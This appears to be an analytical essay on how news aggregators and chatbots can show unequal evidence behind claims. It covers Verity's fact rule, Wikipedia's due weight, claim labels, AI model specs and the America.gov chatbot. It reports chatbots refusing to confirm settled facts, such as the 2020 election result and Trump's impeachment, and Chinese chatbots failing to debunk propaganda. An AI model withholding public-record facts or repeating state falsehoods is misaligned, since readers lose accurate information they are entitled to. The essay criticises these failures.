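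Real services would fall somewhere in between, because they use different prompts and search results. Services built on different models can share errors too. In late May 2025, weeks after Leo XIV became pope, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told broadcasters that the pope was Francis. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Forum AI found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes in a comparison of childcare costs, and all exaggerated how unusual the United States is. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and often find the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who investigated separately.

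Some shared errors favour a government. In a NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026), which also reports that Western businesses are increasingly using Chinese models. An aggregator that chose one of these models for its price could repeat these falsehoods under its own name, and its readers might be unable to tell which model it used.

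A shared model makes some mistakes quicker to fix, since one repair can reach every service that uses it. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions. But such a repair doesn't correct pages that other services have already published, and a model may later find those pages in a search and count them as evidence.

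## Ways to present claims with unequal support

An aggregator can include a weak claim and still show readers that it is weak. Designers have at least six ways to do this and can combine them. The table applies each to the invented town where nine of ten independent laboratory tests found too much lead in the water.

| Design | What the aggregator might print | Main cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
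| Facts apart from interpretation | Under "Facts", the ten results; under "Views", who is to blame | Deciding what counts as a fact | Critics of false balance: one side can turn a fact into a "view" by denying it |
| Space by due weight | Nine sentences on the high results, one on the low result | Measuring each view's support in reliable sources | Critics of platform power: whoever lists the reliable sources decides the outcome |
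| Weight-of-evidence statement | "Nine of ten independent tests found too much lead" | Finding and counting the evidence | Critics of platform power: the platform becomes a referee |
| Claim-level label | "Well supported" beside the claim, with links to the tests | Checking claims one by one | Critics of platform power: the choice of claims to check can favour one side |
| Abstention | "We found no good evidence that the nine tests were faulty" | Setting a minimum level of support | Defenders of showing every side: readers may miss a minority view that is right |
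| Stated probability | "An 11th test would have about an 83 percent chance of finding too much lead" | Making forecasts and checking them later | All three camps: the number may look more exact than the evidence is |

The 83 percent comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary result of each kind to the real ones, giving (9 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 0.83. The rule assumes that nobody knows anything else about the water.

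### Verity's facts and narratives

Verity is a working aggregator that separates facts from interpretation. The Improve the News Foundation, a nonprofit that grew out of an MIT project led by the physicist Max Tegmark, launched it in 2023. The foundation's earlier service sorted articles by political slant. Users liked the technology but wanted a clearer line between facts and interpretation, according to Verity's own entry for the Shorty Awards. According to another entry, Shorty Awards' *Verity*, software now groups coverage from more than 5,000 sources and drafts each story, and human editors review every draft.

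A Verity story lists facts and then "narratives". For disputes about what happened, Verity's *FAQs* define a fact as something that sources on opposite sides agree on, such as CNN and Fox News for a story about abortion in the US. For disputes about what somebody claimed, the editors prefer a primary source, which they treat as proof only that the person made the claim. They write the narratives to give the strongest arguments on each side, and a narrative need not summarise any single article. Mill also wanted people to hear the strongest arguments on each side, but from those who believe them.

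Agreement between opponents is fairly good evidence for a claim, and an editor can look for it without being an expert. But outlets can agree on a mistake, as they did about the fire extinguisher.

A bigger problem is that either side can veto a fact. Suppose left-leaning outlets report that large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and right-leaning outlets say there is one. Under Verity's rule, "there is no link" isn't a fact, however good the studies are. The editors could still report the finding, but only as a claim by the researchers. The result also depends on which outlets represent each side. "Biden won the 2020 election" counts as a fact if the outlets are CNN and Fox News, but might not if a website that calls the election stolen replaces Fox News.

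Verity's *Behind the Scenes*, a lesson for students, gives an example from Cameroon. Al Jazeera and Reuters agreed that protesters had accused President Paul Biya of electoral fraud, and that the constitutional council had rejected the opposition's complaints for insufficient evidence or lack of jurisdiction. The agreed account is accurate, but it combines two different reasons, because a council that lacks jurisdiction may never have weighed the evidence. Readers also can't learn from it whether there was fraud. Perhaps nobody could have answered that question that week, but even when somebody can, a list of agreed facts may leave the answer out.

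Verity asks ChatGPT to score outlets from 1 to 5 on a left-right scale and an establishment scale, and people check a random sample of the scores. If editors rely on these scores to find opposing sources, ChatGPT's estimate of an outlet's politics affects what Verity calls a fact.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Verity (improvethenews.org)* puts the service in the least biased category with high factual reporting, and AllSides rates it Center. Neither rating measures whether readers can tell which claims are better supported. The service's audience seems fairly small. Improve the News Foundation's *Verity* reports 1.5 million website users since 2023, while Ground News had nearly eight million visits in one month.

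### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent every significant view found in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't mention modern flat-Earth belief, while the article about that belief describes it at length and makes clear that it's wrong. The policy also includes a warning that treating views as equally valid can create false balance.

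The rule fixes the worst fault of an equal-space template, but prominence in reliable sources is only a stand-in for evidence. In April 2020, the rule would have given the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin very little space. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors have barred most uses of the Daily Mail since 2017, and conservatives complain that such decisions mostly affect outlets on their side.

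Wikipedia's volunteers can argue over an article for months, but an aggregator can't do that with an hour-old story. Giving the better-supported claim more space may also do little by itself, judging by Schmid and colleagues' experiments with panels that had more speakers on one side.

Due weight is an especially poor rule for disagreements about values. If 80 percent of reliable outlets favour one side of the abortion debate, that is no reason to give the other side's moral argument a fifth of the space.

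### Statements and labels

A weight-of-evidence statement probably gives the most benefit for the effort of the six designs. It takes one sentence, an editor can often copy it from an article already on the page, and experiments suggest that it offsets some of the harm done by a falsely balanced article. It should describe the evidence, as in "Seventeen studies in seven countries found no link," so that readers can check it. Many readers don't trust experts enough to accept "experts agree there is no link."

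Claim-level labels are more precise but take much more work. A service that carries 1,000 stories a day, each with 20 factual claims, has 20,000 claims to check. At ten minutes per claim, one person can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the service would need about 417 checkers. In practice it would have to use software or check only some claims. If it checks only some, it should mark the rest "not checked", because readers may otherwise assume that an unlabelled claim passed.

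Our.News tried a cheaper version, with "nutrition" labels for whole articles. *Our.News creates 'nutritional' fact-checking labels* reports that each label combined publisher information, fact-checkers' findings, and readers' own ratings of qualities such as spin and accuracy. Richard Zack, the chief executive, wanted audiences to take part, arguing that "You can't fight misinformation by telling people what's true or false". Readers are good judges of whether an article was useful to them, but their accuracy ratings may mostly reflect what they already believed.

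Zack's point is a better argument against bare verdicts than against labels in general. A platform that labels a claim "False" is asking readers to accept its judgement. If the label is "based on one police statement" instead, readers can see why they should be careful and can disagree.

### Abstention and probabilities

Leaving the list of opposing views empty has almost no downside, and it could have kept the bullet about the Klan out of the Los Angeles Times. Defenders of showing every side could reasonably worry that a biased system, or one that searches too little, would leave the list empty too often. An aggregator can partly address this worry by explaining what it searched and inviting readers to send what it missed.

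A chatbot can avoid inventing objections to a claim and still answer questions about it. Ahead of the 2024 US election, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini would not confirm that Joe Biden had won in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft (rightly) lack confidence in their AI chatbots*. Google's policy of avoiding all election results was even-handed and avoided the risk of a wrong answer, but it treated a settled fact like an open question.

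Probabilities suit predictions, which nobody can verify in advance. Improve the News Foundation's *Verity news* describes "nerd narratives" that Verity takes from Metaculus, a community that forecasts events. An advantage of forecasts is that people can score them later. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

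A forecast can be scored only if the event is precise. "Vaccine policy will cause outbreaks" is too vague, but "Florida will report at least 100 measles cases next year" would work. Most news stories have no such forecast, and an aggregator that asked a language model to invent one would give readers a precise number with little evidence to support it.

### Written rules for AI systems

Aggregators that use language models also depend on how developers want those models to behave. OpenAI (2025) sets out the behaviour it intends for its models in its Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On most moral questions, they should give context without taking a side, but they should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When there are several perspectives, they should give the best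 arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

This is close to due weight, but the passage doesn't rank acceptance against evidence, and the two can conflict, as they did over the laboratory theory. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* suggested the simpler approach of having models separate empirical claims from value judgements rather than present "both sides".

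Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. It asks for balanced information on contested questions and, by default, no personal opinions on the most divisive ones. It says this does not excuse false balance, and that where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome. It reserves reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, which is a better test than whether the topic is political.

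Both companies let business customers change these defaults. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and admits that users may not know about the instruction. An aggregator that tells a model to give both sides equal space could get false balance from a model whose default is to avoid it. Even without such an instruction, models don't always follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's published tests of how well models follow them, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises.

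The US government has rules for the AI models its agencies buy, but those rules don't bind private aggregators. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and obtain basic documentation from vendors.

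The order doesn't require equal space for opposing claims, and an accurate answer that embarrasses one party should satisfy both principles. But the order names only one side's ideology as its example, which gives critics of platform power another reason to worry about who defines neutrality.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses Gemini and Grok and bases its answers on official government sources. In *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Weissert (2026) reports that the Associated Press asked the chatbot about Trump's claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. The chatbot answered that federal sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". It added that isolated election crimes had occurred and that prosecutors had brought cases.

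This is a good short weight-of-evidence statement because it gives the finding, identifies the kind of source, and includes the part of the opposing claim that is true. A summary that said "Trump says the election was stolen, while Democrats disagree" would also be accurate, but readers who didn't already know whether the election was stolen wouldn't find out. An earlier version of Claude made a similar mistake. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, it called fraud allegations in Georgia "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld Biden's win.

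The source also helped, because people who dismiss newspapers as biased against Trump have less reason to dismiss a website that his own administration built. AllSides labelled Newsweek's report on the chatbot as Center and the AP's as Lean Left (AllSides' *We Asked Trump's New AI Government Site About His Controversial Claims* (2026)), but nobody could use those labels to work out who won the 2020 election.

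A weakness of relying on official sources is that officials can change them. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot contradicted Trump's claim that the US required 72 shots for children and pointed to material from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But in November 2025 the CDC had rewritten its page on vaccines and autism to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. A chatbot that relied on that page would quote its source correctly but mislead readers about the research.

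The chatbot also stopped giving some direct answers while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It began declining "political questions", including whether the House had impeached him and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies. Both are matters of public record. On September 30 it told users that it didn't provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", although it still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

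In *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering*, the blogger robcruise (2026) argued that the site's refusals to answer conflicted with the administration's own rules on truthful AI. A refusal may not technically break those rules, because it isn't a false statement. But it withholds information the government has from the public, and OpenAI's Model Spec describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda".

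### The Florida story, redesigned

The Ground News item on Florida's vaccine mandates had a wrong headline, a graph of the outlets' political leanings and a few AI-written bullets. To show the evidence, an editor could start by splitting the coverage into separate claims and writing down what supports each.

| Claim | Support | What the editor could print |
|---|---|---|
| Florida has ended all school vaccine mandates | None; the surgeon general announced a plan | "Florida plans to end school vaccine mandates. Some changes need the legislature's approval." |
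| Vaccines prevented 508 million illnesses | A CDC estimate, from a model, for US children born from 1994 to 2023 over their lifetimes | The figure, with those details |
| Fewer children will get vaccinated | Coverage rose in California after it ended personal-belief exemptions, but Sweden has high coverage without mandates | "Probably true, but nobody knows how large the drop would be" |
| Measles outbreaks will follow | Measles spreads more easily when coverage falls below about 95 percent; Texas had more than 750 cases | "More likely if coverage falls; the timing and size are unknown" |
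| Other states will copy Florida | Experts' expectations | "Unknown" |

The table helps both sides. The first row corrects an error that made the change look complete, and the third adds the best factual argument against mandates, which the original bullets left out. The California evidence is also weaker than it looks, because schools there tightened other admission rules around the same time. An editor with more time would add Florida's current vaccination rate, since a fall from 97 percent would matter less at first than a fall from 90 percent.

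The value judgements then get similar space, written as strongly as their holders would write them:

> **For parental choice:** Parents are responsible for their children's medical care. The state should not make schooling depend on a medical procedure that a parent rejects, even if the procedure is safe and most parents want it. Officials who think vaccination is wise should persuade people rather than compel them.

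> **For mandates:** Some children are too young or too ill for certain vaccines and rely on others being vaccinated. The law requires children to attend school, so the state should make school reasonably safe. One family's freedom does not include the right to expose another family's child to a preventable disease.

Neither argument depends on a false claim about vaccines. If a supporter of parental choice also says that the MMR vaccine causes autism, the editor moves that statement to the factual table and reports the studies against it. The editor does the same if a supporter of mandates says that every unvaccinated child will catch measles. It would also help readers to know that Florida already allowed medical and religious exemptions, so the dispute was partly about parents who object for other reasons.

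Finally, the editor lists what is unknown. On the first afternoon, the unknowns included which vaccines the health department could drop on its own and whether lawmakers would approve dropping the rest. Four days later the department answered part of this, and the editor could replace the top line with "The first change would cover chickenpox and a few other illnesses, and would probably take about 90 days" and note that the page had changed.

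The page could keep its links to left, centre and right outlets, so people who want every side shown would still have that. Critics of platform power might still object to the label "probably true" in the third row. The editor has to make that judgement, but readers can see the evidence beside it and disagree.

### The procedure in general

An aggregator could apply the same method to other stories:

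1. Split the coverage into single claims, and record who made each one and when.
2. Decide whether evidence could show the claim to be true or false. If it couldn't, give the main positions similar space in their holders' strongest terms, and stop here.
3. Trace each report to its origin, and count copies once.
4. Look for a fact-check, study or official record about that exact claim, and link to it with its date.
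5. Choose the wording:
   - If nearly all the good evidence points one way, state the finding and give the best reason for any serious dissent.
   - If good evidence points both ways, describe the split, with numbers if possible.
   - If there is little good evidence, write "not known" and explain what would settle the question.
6. If no objection has adequate support, leave the opposing-view slot empty and tell readers why.
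7. Swap the parties in the text and read it again. If the wording now looks unfair, rewrite it.
8. Have a person check the headline and any claim that could seriously harm someone. Then set a time to look again.

Software can do much of steps 1, 3 and 4, though it makes the kinds of mistakes that the EBU and NewsGuard found. Step 5 needs the most judgement and is the most open to bias. An aggregator can limit one source of bias by checking every claim in the headline and opening sentence, so that nobody chooses which side's claims to examine. It can also publish a log of its wording and later changes, so that outsiders can see whether its mistakes favour one party.

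### A dispute with thin evidence

The question of why America.gov stopped answering is a good test of the procedure because people drew conclusions within hours. Fortune said in its headline that the White House had made the chatbot stop, and Legum wrote that the administration had censored it. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

The refusals are easy to establish, but they were inconsistent. Legum found that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it that afternoon, and had resumed answering similar questions by evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, describes refusals on Wednesday morning, when the chatbot was still telling a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting direct answers too.

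David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz there could be innocent explanations. The models might treat factual questions about elections as borderline and fall on either side by chance, or Gemini and Grok might handle such questions differently. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the chatbot's guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wanted.

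The direct answers on launch morning don't rule out chance. If the chatbot had refused half of such questions at random from the start, ten testers would all have got answers only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰), but this assumes that their results were independent. America.gov says that it may store some answers and reuse them for up to two hours, so several testers could have seen the same answer.

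The procedure therefore leads to the third option in step 5. On the evening of September 30, an aggregator could have printed: "America.gov refused to answer some questions about the 2020 election that it answered at other times. It is not known whether anyone ordered this. The chatbot's instructions, and a record of when they changed, would help settle it." The aggregator shouldn't add a left-leaning theory and a right-leaning theory for balance, because neither would tell readers more about the cause. But it could give both sides space on whether a government chatbot should answer election questions at all, because that is largely a question of values.
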